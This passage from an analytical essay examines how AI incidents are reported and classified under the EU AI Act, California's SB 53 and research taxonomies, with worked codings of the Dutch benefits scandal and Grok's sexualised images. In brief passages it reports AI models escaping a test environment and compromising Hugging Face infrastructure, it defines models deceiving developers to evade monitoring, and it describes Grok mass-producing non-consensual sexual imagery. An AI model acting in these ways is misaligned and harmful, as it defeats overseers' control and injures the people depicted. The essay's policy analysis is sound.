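The starting date of the reporting duty is harder to establish. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave it as August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU then adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

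Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, but two other provisions leave it with almost nothing to apply to. First, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed. Second, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act generally applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This limit covers every high-risk system now on sale. The reporting duty therefore probably begins on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, though no provision gives these dates for Article 73 itself.

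Many older systems will remain exempt even then. If a company first sold its triage software in 2026, it can keep selling the same model without reporting incidents until it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a design change. Notifications in the first years will therefore come mostly from new and redesigned products, and a rise in the total may only mean that companies have replaced their older products.

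Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, and argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An escape like this is alarming mainly because of the harm it could have caused, which is hard to express in a list of harms that have occurred.

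### California's categories

California's legislature included some dangers as well as harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds:

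- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, roughly one in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
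- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The last kind requires no harm, though it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. The other three require harm, and two of them also specify a cause. The list therefore mixes categories that a database would normally put in separate fields. If thieves stole a model and used it to kill 60 people, the event could fit both the first and second kinds.

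The overlap matters little for reporting, because developers must report all four kinds to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A researcher would have more difficulty with the figures, because ten critical safety incidents could be ten disasters or ten deceptive models that hurt nobody. A useful count would have to separate the kinds.

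SB 53 also covers far fewer interests than the AI Act. If a frontier model exposed a million medical records or discriminated against thousands of patients, those facts alone would not meet any of the law's four definitions. SB 53 can use one authority and mostly one deadline partly because it leaves these harms to other laws.

### One lead authority or several

The hospital's situation is a good argument for giving each incident a primary category in law. Just after a patient's death, the hospital and the maker have to prepare four reports with different deadlines, and no authority receives a full account. If the law treated health as the primary interest, the medical device authority could receive a single report by one deadline and send copies to the other authorities.

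A lead authority could also settle conflicts between instructions. A cybersecurity agency may want the maker to replace the faulty update immediately. But under Article 73, the maker must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Someone has to decide whether to save a copy first and how long the hospital can wait.

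The Omnibus moves some way towards this model. It makes the AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the Act against many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights also send their requests for documents under the Act to the market surveillance authority, though they keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

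Supporters of separate authorities can reply that the interests need different expertise and remedies, and that no one remedy would be a good substitute for the others. A data protection authority can order the hospital to warn the people whose records were copied. A medical device authority can take the software off the market, and an equality body may be able to help the 400 patients who waited too long.

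Separate deadlines also have advantages. A cybersecurity team can use a warning within 24 hours, even one with few details, because other hospitals may have installed the same update. Evidence of discrimination may take weeks of statistical work. A single deadline for a full report would be too late for the security problem or too early to assess the discrimination.

Choosing the lead authority would raise the same problem as choosing robbery's main object. In the hospital case, a rule based on severity would make health the primary interest, but one based on the earliest harm might make it privacy. The choice would matter in practice because an understaffed authority would probably investigate its own subject first.

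A single entry point would answer most of the first argument while keeping the authorities separate. The Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of a wider package. Companies would submit reports under several laws, including the GDPR and NIS2, through one portal, which would pass them to the relevant authorities. The proposal would also extend the GDPR reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 did not make these changes because it amends only the AI Act and the EU's regulations on aviation and machinery.

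With such a portal, the hospital and the maker could each send a short first notice by their earliest deadline and add details about each harm by the later deadlines. The law would still need to name an authority to coordinate instructions. A poor choice of authority would do less damage than under a single-authority system, because the other authorities would already have the report and could act on it themselves.

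## Three research classifications from 2026

The choice of label matters in research as well as in law because it can determine what the data appear to show. Three projects from 2026 handle overlapping harms differently. DISC, a dataset that compares AI incidents with company filings, assigns each incident one type of risk. RiskNet allows several domains of risk per incident. HARM66+ lists 66 types of harm that are intended to be mutually exclusive, although one event is expected to involve several of them.

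### Comparing incidents with company filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* tested whether companies had disclosed the kind of risk that later led to an AI incident. Its dataset contains 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company had filed both before and after the event.

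They compared incidents and filings using the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, which they call risk types. Coders gave each incident one type, but gave each passage in a filing every type it mentioned. An incident counts as covered if the company had disclosed its type before the incident and still did so in its next filing, which was true of 845 incidents. In 99 cases the company disclosed the type only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. The remaining 950, or 50.0% of all incidents, were "missed", meaning the company disclosed the type neither before nor after.

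The main coder was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents, and the two models' kappa for risk type was between 0.88 and 0.90 over three runs. Opus and a human coder had a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels on 100 incidents. Disagreement between coders therefore probably had little effect on the 50% figure.

The figure describes only a subset of AI incidents. Most incidents dropped out because they involved no company registered with the Commission, and five companies account for 76% of those that remained. Incidents involving malicious actors make up 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the matched incidents, since reports often don't name the company whose system the offenders used. The figure is also an average over ten years in which companies began to disclose far more, and the missed share fell from 68%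 in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

The researchers also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The share of incidents whose type the company had already disclosed stayed at 45%, the same as in the real data. So the overall result depends mostly on how many types each company listed, and very little on which of its incidents had which type.

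The labels matter much more for the differences between kinds of harm. With the real labels, companies had already disclosed the type for 62% of system failures, such as security flaws and unreliable software, but for only 1% of "social system harms", which include disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. After shuffling, the shares were 54% and 29%. The gap between the two groups is better evidence of what companies leave out than the 50% figure.

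### How the codebook handles several harms

The codebook requires coders to choose the "primary risk the incident realised" and includes tie-breaking rules. For example, if an attack on an AI system leaks personal data, the coder must choose the security attack type and leave out the privacy type.

A separate field in DISC can hold several kinds of harm. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and then took over the accounts. The coders chose security vulnerabilities as the risk type and recorded both economic and reputational harm. The researchers did not use the harm field to decide whether Meta had disclosed the risk.

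One of the tie-breaking rules concerns fabricated political media. If a fake video of a minister spreads on a social network, coders must label it as disinformation and surveillance if journalists trace it to a political campaign, but as false or misleading information if nobody finds out who made it. 97% of incidents with the disinformation label are missed, compared with 30% to 42% of those labelled as false information. Many companies tell investors that their AI may produce inaccurate content, while at most 2% mention disinformation or surveillance. A journalist's discovery could therefore turn a covered incident into a missed one, even though the company's disclosures and the video's effects stayed the same.

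### What a second label could change

In March 2020, researchers reported that speech recognition systems from five companies made almost twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. The coders labelled this as unequal performance across groups. None of the five companies had disclosed that type of risk, so the incident is missed.

Microsoft was one of the five. Its annual report from August 2019 contained the sentence "Datasets may be insufficient or contain biased information." The same sentence was in its 2018 report, where the coders treated it as disclosing unfair discrimination and therefore counted another incident as covered. In that incident, emotion recognition software interpreted Black basketball players' faces as more negative than white players'.

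If the speech recognition incident had "unfair discrimination" as a second label, it would probably count as covered too. The study's rules require only one company's disclosure, so it would not matter that the other four mentioned no AI harms. The second label would be reasonable, since a product that works badly for Black customers also treats them unequally. The codebook rules it out because coders must use the performance type when they can measure a difference in accuracy.

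A second label would also require a new matching rule. If disclosing either type is enough, second labels can only reduce the missed share. Requiring a company to have disclosed both can only increase it, because the speech recognition incident would still be missed and so would some incidents that now count as covered.

The researchers did not test second labels. They tested whether broader categories would change the result.

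| Basis for a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 950 (50.0%) | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 804 (42.3%) | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 485 (25.5%) | 20% | 33% |

The last row shows the limit on how many matches second labels could add. The companies in those 485 incidents disclosed no AI harm, so no extra label could produce a match. If disclosing any one of an incident's types counted as a match, the missed share would be between 25.5% and 50.0%.

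Second labels would probably narrow the gap between system failures and social system harms but not close it. To bring the missed share for social system harms down to the 33% for system failures, about 110 of the 169 social system incidents would need a second type that the company had disclosed, and the labels for system failures would have to stay the same.

The researchers prefer the 24 types because the broader domains combine harms that companies treat differently. If coders used the domains, a company that mentioned inaccurate chatbot answers would get credit for disclosing damage to the whole information ecosystem. This is a good reason to use narrow categories, but not to allow only one per incident, since coders could assign two of the 24 types.

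They also call the 50% figure conservative, because many matches rest on very general sentences. Two language models checked 94 covered incidents, and each found that the company's text described the harm in 89 of them. But almost half of those descriptions concerned the company's AI as a whole or a different system, so a stricter comparison would count more incidents as missed. Assigning only one type to each incident may bias the figure in the other direction. Checking covered incidents can't reveal this bias, because it affects only missed ones. A follow-up study could sample missed incidents and look for other harms in them that the company had disclosed.

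### Several domains but one cause

The *RiskNet* researchers started with about 683 million records, mostly news articles in English and Chinese. Software found 777,100 reports about AI risks, of which 264,776 described a specific event. The researchers grouped these reports into 54,386 incidents.

The incident count can depend heavily on how reports are grouped. In an early version, the software put reports A and C together if A matched B and B matched C. This produced a single "incident" with more than 260,000 reports, almost the entire collection. In the final version, a report can join an incident only if it matches every report already in it. This rule sometimes splits one event into several, and in a test it divided 351 known incidents into 476 groups. At the same rate across the dataset, the 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 incidents.

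In RiskNet, an incident can have several domain tags but only one EU risk level and one causal tag. The causal tag combines the MIT tracker's labels for who or what was responsible, intent and timing. In the Instagram case, the hackers acted deliberately, while the support assistant made an unintentional mistake. A coder could record both a security problem and misuse by malicious actors, but would have to choose one of the two causes. The record would not show which harm that cause belonged to.

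The researchers built a set of 2,285 incidents to test the labels. A language model proposed labels, two experts independently reviewed them, and a third settled disagreements. The experts reached a kappa of 0.74. This may overstate how much they would agree without help, since both could see the model's suggestions. The paper gives only one kappa for the whole exercise and does not explain how it treats incidents with several domain tags.

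The paper also does not report how many incidents have more than one domain tag. This number can't be worked out from its table of common subdomains, led by lack of capability or robustness at 19.78%, because the percentages could be shares of incidents or of tags. RiskNet's design allows overlapping harms, but its published figures don't show how common they are.

### Measuring agreement between sets of labels

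Suppose two coders classify the tax-office case using the seven domains. Both choose malicious actors, but one adds privacy and the other adds misinformation. Three common measures give different values for the coders' agreement.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-set match | 1 if the sets are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | Labels both chose ÷ labels at least one chose | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
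| Hamming loss | Labels only one chose ÷ all labels on the list | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |

For the first two measures, a higher number means more agreement. For Hamming loss, a lower number does.

Exact-set match is the strictest measure, because one extra label counts as complete disagreement. If two coders chose the same four labels for an incident and one added a fifth, their exact-set match would be 0 but their Jaccard similarity would be 0.8. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores could mistake many small differences for serious disagreement.

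Hamming loss depends on the length of the label list because it counts every label that both coders left out as an agreement. If the coders in the tax-office example had 25 subdomains to choose from and still differed on two, the loss would fall from 0.29 to 0.08, but their Jaccard similarity would still be one third.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, use the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck to illustrate the problem. Viewers may disagree about which it is, but they all agree that it isn't a horse. Adding more irrelevant animals to the list of possible labels would raise their measured agreement without making them agree any more about the rabbit and the duck.

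They also give a worked example in which three annotators label four sentences using a list of 31 kinds of bias. The annotators agree on 91.4% of the yes-or-no decisions. But most labels are rare, so about 88.8% agreement would be expected by chance, and the corrected score is only

(0.914 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.23

The annotators never used 20 of the 31 labels. Excluding those labels lowers raw agreement to 75.8% but does not change the corrected score. The corrected score does depend on what the method assumes about chance agreement, and two other standard methods give 0.90 and 0.83 for the same annotations. Menzner and Leidner therefore recommend choosing the method before seeing the results, and reporting the full list of labels and the agreement on each.

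Cases where coders leave the same category blank are sometimes worth counting. When an engineer leaves a box blank on an aircraft inspection form, it normally means they checked the part and found no defect. A coder who leaves "privacy" blank may have ruled it out or never thought about it. Separate yes-or-no questions, like those in CSET's taxonomy, make it more likely that the coder considered each harm.

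These differences affect how to read RiskNet's results. The model that labelled the full dataset has a reported accuracy of 84.5% for domains and 93.4% for subdomains. The paper calls this measure subset accuracy, another name for exact-set match, but the figures are almost certainly the share of correct yes-or-no decisions, because they are almost exactly one minus the Hamming loss. If 84.5% of the sets had matched exactly, the model would have had to get all seven domains wrong in nearly all the remaining incidents to produce the reported loss, which is implausible.

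The model also does worse on subdomains than the percentages suggest. A Hamming loss of 0.1556 over seven domains is about 1.1 wrong decisions per incident, while a loss of 0.0657 over 25 subdomains is about 1.6. If incidents average fewer than 1.6 subdomain tags, a model that never assigned any would have a lower loss. The paper's F1 score pooled over all labels, which gives no credit for labels correctly left off, is also lower for subdomains (0.58) than for domains (0.67).

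The model's single-label results are mixed. It chose the right EU risk level for only 54% of the test incidents, even though each incident has just one level. The researchers recommend using RiskNet's labels for aggregate analysis rather than for judging individual incidents, but errors this common could also distort totals if they favour particular levels.

### Exclusive categories and exclusive assignment

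Two categories are mutually exclusive if no single harm belongs to both. Assignment is exclusive if each incident gets only one category. These are separate choices because one incident can cause several harms, each in a different category.

In symbols, let *c*(*h*) be the one category to which a harm *h* belongs. The labels for an incident *x* are then

*F*(*x*) = {*c*(*h*) : *h* is a harm caused by *x*}

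Each harm has one category, and *F*(*x*) has one label for each different category among the incident's harms. DISC and RiskNet both use the MIT taxonomy, so their assignment rules explain why one gives an incident a single label and the other can give it several.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* makes a similar distinction in its HARM66+ taxonomy. The types are meant to be exclusive, but a harm observed in a particular setting can correspond to "one or more" of them. In the paper's example, a school's automated decisions reduce students' control over their own education. This harm directly matches the type for loss of individual control, contributes to cognitive manipulation, and under some conditions also involves algorithmic discrimination. The paper uses the term "multiplicity" for a system's capacity to cause several distinct harms at once.

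Their main argument for the categories is a non-reducibility test. They kept a category, and called it orthogonal, if removing it would leave some morally important harms that the other categories could not fully express. They report that every category passed.

The test can show that a category is needed, but not that it is exclusive. If *C*ᵢ is the set of harms in one category, passing the test means that

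*C*ᵢ ⊄ the union of all the other categories

Exclusivity is stricter than this test, because it requires that *C*ᵢ ∩ *C*ⱼ = ∅ for every other category *C*ⱼ. Two overlapping circles can both pass the test, since each contains an area outside the other.

Some of the 66 types seem to overlap in this way. The list has one type for loss of money and assets and another for fraud, scams or financial exploitation. The first is needed to classify savings lost through a faulty trading program, and the second to classify the deception of a victim whose bank refunded the money. But the money stolen in the tax-office case fits both types, and a list of exclusive types should give each harm only one label.

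Loss of trust is harder to classify. It could fit "Reputational and Trust Harm", "Attack against Social Institutions", "Collapse of Epistemic Trust" or "Breach of Trust", each of which is a separate type or part of one. The higher-level categories separate some of these, since one covers companies and another covers personal relationships. But a coder would still have to decide whether taxpayers who ignore the tax office's calls have stopped trusting an institution or have lost the ability to tell real calls from fake ones. The designers report that the taxonomy covers all the harms from more than 1,500 AI incidents, but not whether independent coders would put the same harm under the same type, which would test exclusivity more directly.

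HARM66+ also has a separate list of entities that can suffer harm. Besides people, animals and organisations, it includes "Relational Trust and Legitimacy", defined as the perceived legitimacy of actors and systems based on fair, honest and consistent behaviour. A coder could therefore record damage to trust in the tax-office case even if they could not name anyone who suffered it. Neither DISC nor RiskNet has a category specifically for this loss.

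Listing trust as an entity creates a new risk of double counting. The same list includes public institutions, so a coder could enter both the tax office and people's trust in it as victims. If the only evidence is that fewer taxpayers answer the phone, both entries describe the same loss. A second entry would be justified if the office had also suffered another harm, such as having to pay staff to write to everyone who hung up.

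## Two incidents coded under each scheme

The tax-office case is invented, so its facts are settled. With a real incident, coders also have to decide which harms the AI system caused and what counts as one incident. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of deciding which harms the system caused, because several official bodies have investigated it. The sexualised images that the chatbot Grok produced in the winter of 2025–26 are a good test of deciding what counts as one incident.

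### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits arm of the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims for childcare and rent allowances its staff should check by hand. Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), a letter to parliament from the state secretary for finance, describes the model. Staff trained it on thousands of earlier claims that they had found correct or incorrect. Each month the model gave every pending decision a score from 0 to 1, using indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. The average score was 0.05. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

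Nationality was one of the indicators, and applicants without Dutch nationality got a higher score. According to the state secretary, the model scored people with Dutch and another nationality exactly like people with Dutch nationality alone. Many accounts of the scandal differ from the official one on this point. For example, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101*, the algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor.

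Once staff checked a claim, a small mistake could be ruinous. If a document was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, staff could stop the whole allowance and make the parent repay what they had already received. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), criticised this "all or nothing" approach. It also criticised officials for acting against whole groups of parents, knowing that some were probably innocent, and for accusing parents of malice or gross negligence, which barred them from payment plans. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

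The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million that November. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) lists three unlawful uses of nationality data. The benefits office had kept records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities, used nationality as an indicator in the model, and used it when investigating organised fraud. The authority found the second and third uses discriminatory. The first involved the most people, because the office still held such records on more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

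The tax authority received a second fine, of €3.7 million, in April 2022 for its blacklist of suspected fraudsters. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the authority often got personal details wrong and so labelled people as fraudsters by mistake.

### Which harms came from the model

The model selected claims for checking, but staff made every decision about them. Staff did not see the score or know why they had been given a claim. This makes some of the harms fairly easy to tell apart.

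The model caused the unequal scrutiny. A second letter, Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), reports that the model disproportionately selected people who were single, had low incomes or lacked Dutch nationality. Selection also delayed payment, because the office did not pay a selected new claim until someone had checked it. The wait could last months and leave a family short of money.

The demands for full repayment, the accusations of gross negligence and the refusal of payment plans came from officials and the law, and did not require the model. The same is true of the blacklist, the stored records of dual nationality and the use of nationality in fraud investigations.

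The lost allowances are harder to attribute to the model. It selected almost 93,000 claims, including about 26,000 for childcare, and staff cut or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70% of cases. Under CSET's rule, a harm is directly linked to an AI system if it would not have happened without the system. One family's loss may well meet that test, since staff might not otherwise have checked their claim. But without the model, staff would probably have spent the same hours checking other families under the same harsh rules.

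Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, comes close to testing this. It compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that staff had checked because the allowance was large. It found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly. Victims of the scandal made up 146 of 500 people in the model's group and 145 of 500 in the other, excluding claimants whom the researchers had picked because they were recognised victims. The clearest difference was that staff marked more of the model's selections for manual checks of all later changes (233 cases, compared with 186 in the other group).

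The office studied its own conduct, although two outside professors reviewed the work. The researchers also chose both groups to have the same mix of outcomes, with equal numbers of stopped, reduced and unchanged allowances. The study therefore can't show whether families selected by the model were more likely to lose their allowance. It also didn't examine whether any individual decision was right.

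Some harms had both sources. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe) describes a monitoring list of people whom officials suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged signals about anyone on the list for a personal check, and until 2019 staff also used the list to train and test those models. One official's suspicion could lead to more checks and more findings of fraud. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

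The model therefore mostly influenced which families staff checked, while the law and officials determined how a mistake affected them. By January 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whom the model had selected were recognised victims. An early press report in the database's entry gives the number of wrongly accused families as 26,000, so most victims probably came to officials' attention in other ways.

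### The Dutch case under each scheme

The table marks every coding made for this comparison as "author". The other codings come from the AI Incident Database's English page for the incident and its Japanese page, *インシデント 101*, which has more of the labels. The severity scores use the survey thresholds for financial loss and privacy.

| Scheme | Coding of the whole scandal | Coded by |
|---|---|---|
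| Primary object, chosen by gravity | Property; secondary: equal treatment, privacy, trust in the tax authority | Author |
| CSET: note on tangible harm | "financial harm and intangible harm" | AI Incident Database |
| CSET: basis of differential treatment | Nation of origin, citizenship, immigrant status | AI Incident Database |
| CSET: violation of rights | Yes | Author |
| MIT: main subdomain | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | AI Incident Database, by machine |
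| MIT: additional subdomains | 5.2, on lost human agency; 7.3, on weak capability or robustness | AI Incident Database, by machine |
| MIT: severity | Financial loss 4, privacy 4 | Author |
| OECD form: harm types | Economic/property; human or fundamental rights; reputational; public interest | Author |
| EU AI Act limbs | (c) rights: met; (d) property: doubtful; (a) health: only with evidence of serious illness; (b) infrastructure: not met | Author |

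The EU row is hypothetical because the office retired the model before the Act existed. The rights limb is the easiest to apply, since the regulator found breaches of EU data protection law that affected many people. The property limb fits badly because the Commission's draft is written for damaged objects rather than lost allowances.

Several rows depend on which harms the coder attributes to the model. If a coder included only the harms that clearly came from the model, equal treatment would become the primary object and property might drop out. That result matches the MIT label, but the result of applying the gravity rule to the whole scandal does not. Two people applying the same rule could therefore disagree about the primary harm if one coded the scandal and the other coded the model.

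The severity scores change too. If only the 5,500 recognised victims whom the model selected count, an average loss of between about $200 and $18,000 would put the total between $1 million and $100 million, which is level 3. If 26,000 families count instead, an average loss of about $3,900 is enough for level 4. Privacy also reaches level 4, because of the 1.4 million records of dual nationality, which the model did not use.

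The reputational label has the opposite problem, because it covers two harms that a reader would want to separate. Officials branded innocent parents as fraudsters, and the tax authority lost its own good reputation. The database lists both the families and the authority as harmed parties, and also lists the authority as the system's deployer.

One of the machine's additional labels, "loss of human agency", is doubtful because staff still made the decisions about entitlement in this scandal. The source material may partly explain the label, since two of the six reports in the entry are about a different system, a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam. According to the entry, nobody has corrected the machine's labels by hand.

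### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures in the same public threads. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which 23,000 probably showed children.

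xAI first limited image generation to paying subscribers. According to Futurism, X then announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and said that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. The restrictions were only partly effective. Reuters journalists could still get sexualised images of people who had not consented, as the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records.

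Attribution is simpler here than in the Dutch case. Users asked for the images and xAI chose the safeguards, but Grok generated every image, so the direct link that CSET requires is clear. The labels in the table again mix published entries with the author's coding.

| Scheme | Coding of the Grok episode | Coded by |
|---|---|---|
| Primary object, chosen by gravity | Sexual dignity of the people shown; secondary: privacy, mental health, reputation | Author |
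| CSET fields | No tangible harm established; detrimental content: yes; rights: yes; differential treatment: yes, by sex | Author |
| MIT: subdomain | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI Incident Database, by machine |
| MIT: severity | Privacy 3, assuming 1,000 to 1 million identifiable people | Author |
| OECD: harm types | Psychological; human or fundamental rights; in one entry also reputational | OECD |
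| EU AI Act limbs | (c) rights: probably met; (a) health: only if a victim became seriously ill | Author |

Meeting a limb would not by itself have triggered a report under Article 73, since that duty covers only high-risk systems.

The MIT subdomain listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329*, "Exposure to toxic content", is a poor fit because it describes what happened to people who saw the images, while the worst harm was to the people in them. The label also puts the episode in the same broad domain as the Dutch scandal, "Discrimination and toxicity", although the two have very little in common. Readers cannot compare the number of labels either, because the Dutch page has a newer version of the machine classification with additional subdomains, while the Grok page has an older version without them.

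The unit of count matters at least as much as these labels.

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Whole episode | 1 |
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | At least 3 |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | At least 7 |
| People shown in the images | Unknown |
| Images | About 3 million |

The AI Incident Database's main entry holds 29 reports and names Renée Good, a woman whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis, as a harmed party. The database's editors also made a separate entry for images of her, so someone who adds up entries by victim would count her twice. A third entry, listed on the database's *Abuse survivors* page, concerns images of people who had survived abuse.

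The OECD monitor groups news articles, and its entries mostly follow the stages of the coverage. The first known entry, *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026), dates from 3 January. *Grok AI Generates Harmful Sexualized Deepfake Images, Triggers International Investigations* (2026), dated two days later, covers the response in Malaysia and France. *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) covers investigations in Brazil and California. The monitor can therefore record more "incidents" when more governments respond to an episode, even if the episode involves no more images.

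The duplicates also have different labels. The entry that gives the figure of 3 million images lists psychological and rights harms. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026) lists those two and reputational harm. One episode is therefore counted twice under psychological harm, twice under rights harm and once under reputational harm.

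Counting each image as an incident would be worse for a general database. Three million records would outnumber the monitor's 19,438 entries by about 150 to one, so almost any apparent trend in AI harm would be a trend in Grok's output. Images of children would make up only 0.8% of these records, which makes a grave harm look marginal. If the whole episode is coded as one incident, the share involving children is 100%, but of a single record.

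Counting victims would best reflect the interests at stake, since each person has her own privacy and dignity. A woman whom users targeted 500 times would count the same as one they targeted once, so a severity score would still have to distinguish them. But nobody has published the number of people shown in the images, so a practical compromise is to record the episode as one entry, with separate fields for the number of images and the number of victims, and mark the number of victims as unknown.

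### Five incidents and three sets of totals

The totals depend on how analysts count the labels, even when everyone agrees on the incidents and their harms, as the five invented incidents below show. The primary label is the harm that a coder judged most serious.

| Incident | Harms | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A trading program loses an investor's savings | Money | Money |
| 2. A pension office's software underpays pensioners, and many stop using its website | Money, trust | Money |
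| 3. The tax-office calls | Money, privacy, trust | Money |
| 4. A clinic's chatbot publishes therapy notes; one patient has a breakdown and others stop confiding in staff | Privacy, health, trust | Privacy |
| 5. An emergency line's software delays an ambulance, and people in the area stop calling the line | Health, trust | Health |

A single-label count uses only the last column. A full multi-label count adds one to every category that applies. A fractional count gives each incident a weight of one and divides it equally among its labels, so the tax-office calls add one third each to money, privacy and trust.

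| Category | Single label | Full multi-label | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 3 | 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 |
| Trust | 0 | 4 | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 1.67 |
| Health | 1 | 2 | 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 0.83 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| **Total** | **5** | **11** | **5** |

Trust comes last under single labels, first under full counts and second under fractional counts. It was harmed in four of the five incidents but was never the most serious harm, so its count under single labels is zero. Money leads under single labels and fractional counts, partly because one incident harmed only money.

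The full count adds up to 11 because it counts labels rather than incidents. In symbols, if *F*(*x*) is the set of labels for incident *x*, then

sum of the category totals = Σ |*F*(*x*)| = number of incidents × average number of labels

The five incidents have 11 labels in total, an average of 2.2 each. If every incident has at least one label, the total exceeds the number of incidents as soon as one of them has two. This is fine as long as readers know what the figures mean. Four of the five incidents harmed trust, but it would be wrong to say that trust accounts for 36% of incidents, because 36% (4 of 11) is its share of the labels.

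Fractional counting brings the total back to five, so it suits a pie chart or dividing a budget. But the equal shares are arbitrary. Nobody has established that a third of the harm from the tax-office calls was to trust, and a total of 1.67 does not correspond to any set of incidents a reader could look up.

Fractional totals can also change when the harm itself has not. Suppose journalists discover that the tax-office fraudsters' threats made several victims ill. A coder adds "health" to incident 3, and each of its other labels falls from a third to a quarter. The money total drops from 1.83 to 1.75, although the victims have not recovered any money. Under a full count, the new label would raise health by one and leave the other totals unchanged. Fractional counts are therefore a poor choice for following one harm over time, especially if the investigations behind the data are becoming more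 thorough.

Analysts could replace the equal shares with shares based on severity, but they would have to say how much lost trust is as bad as losing a given sum of money. Choosing a single label involves a cruder version of the same comparison, because it assigns the whole incident to one category.

### Label inflation

Under a multi-label scheme, a coder who applies labels liberally can inflate one category's count without removing any incident from another category. Single-label schemes mostly avoid this problem.

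Suppose such a coder adds the doubtful label "trust" to incident 1, reasoning that the investor will surely be warier of trading programs. Under a full count, trust rises from four to five and appears in every incident. Under a fractional count, half of incident 1 moves from money to trust. Money had led before, but trust now leads by 2.17 to 1.33.

An assumption applied routinely affects the results much more than a single label does. Malicious actors account for 38% of the incidents in the MIT tracker's June 2026 data. If a coder assumed that every deception or other malicious use damages trust, the trust category would include at least 38% of incidents, even without evidence that anyone's trust had fallen.

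In the Grok entry's list of harmed parties, "Epistemic integrity" is a borderline case. This tag is for incidents that make it harder to know or verify something. Users requested the images publicly, in the same threads where Grok posted them, so many viewers must have known that the pictures were fake. But anyone could copy an image and share it without the request. An editor could defend the tag, though a stricter one would want an example of someone the pictures misled.

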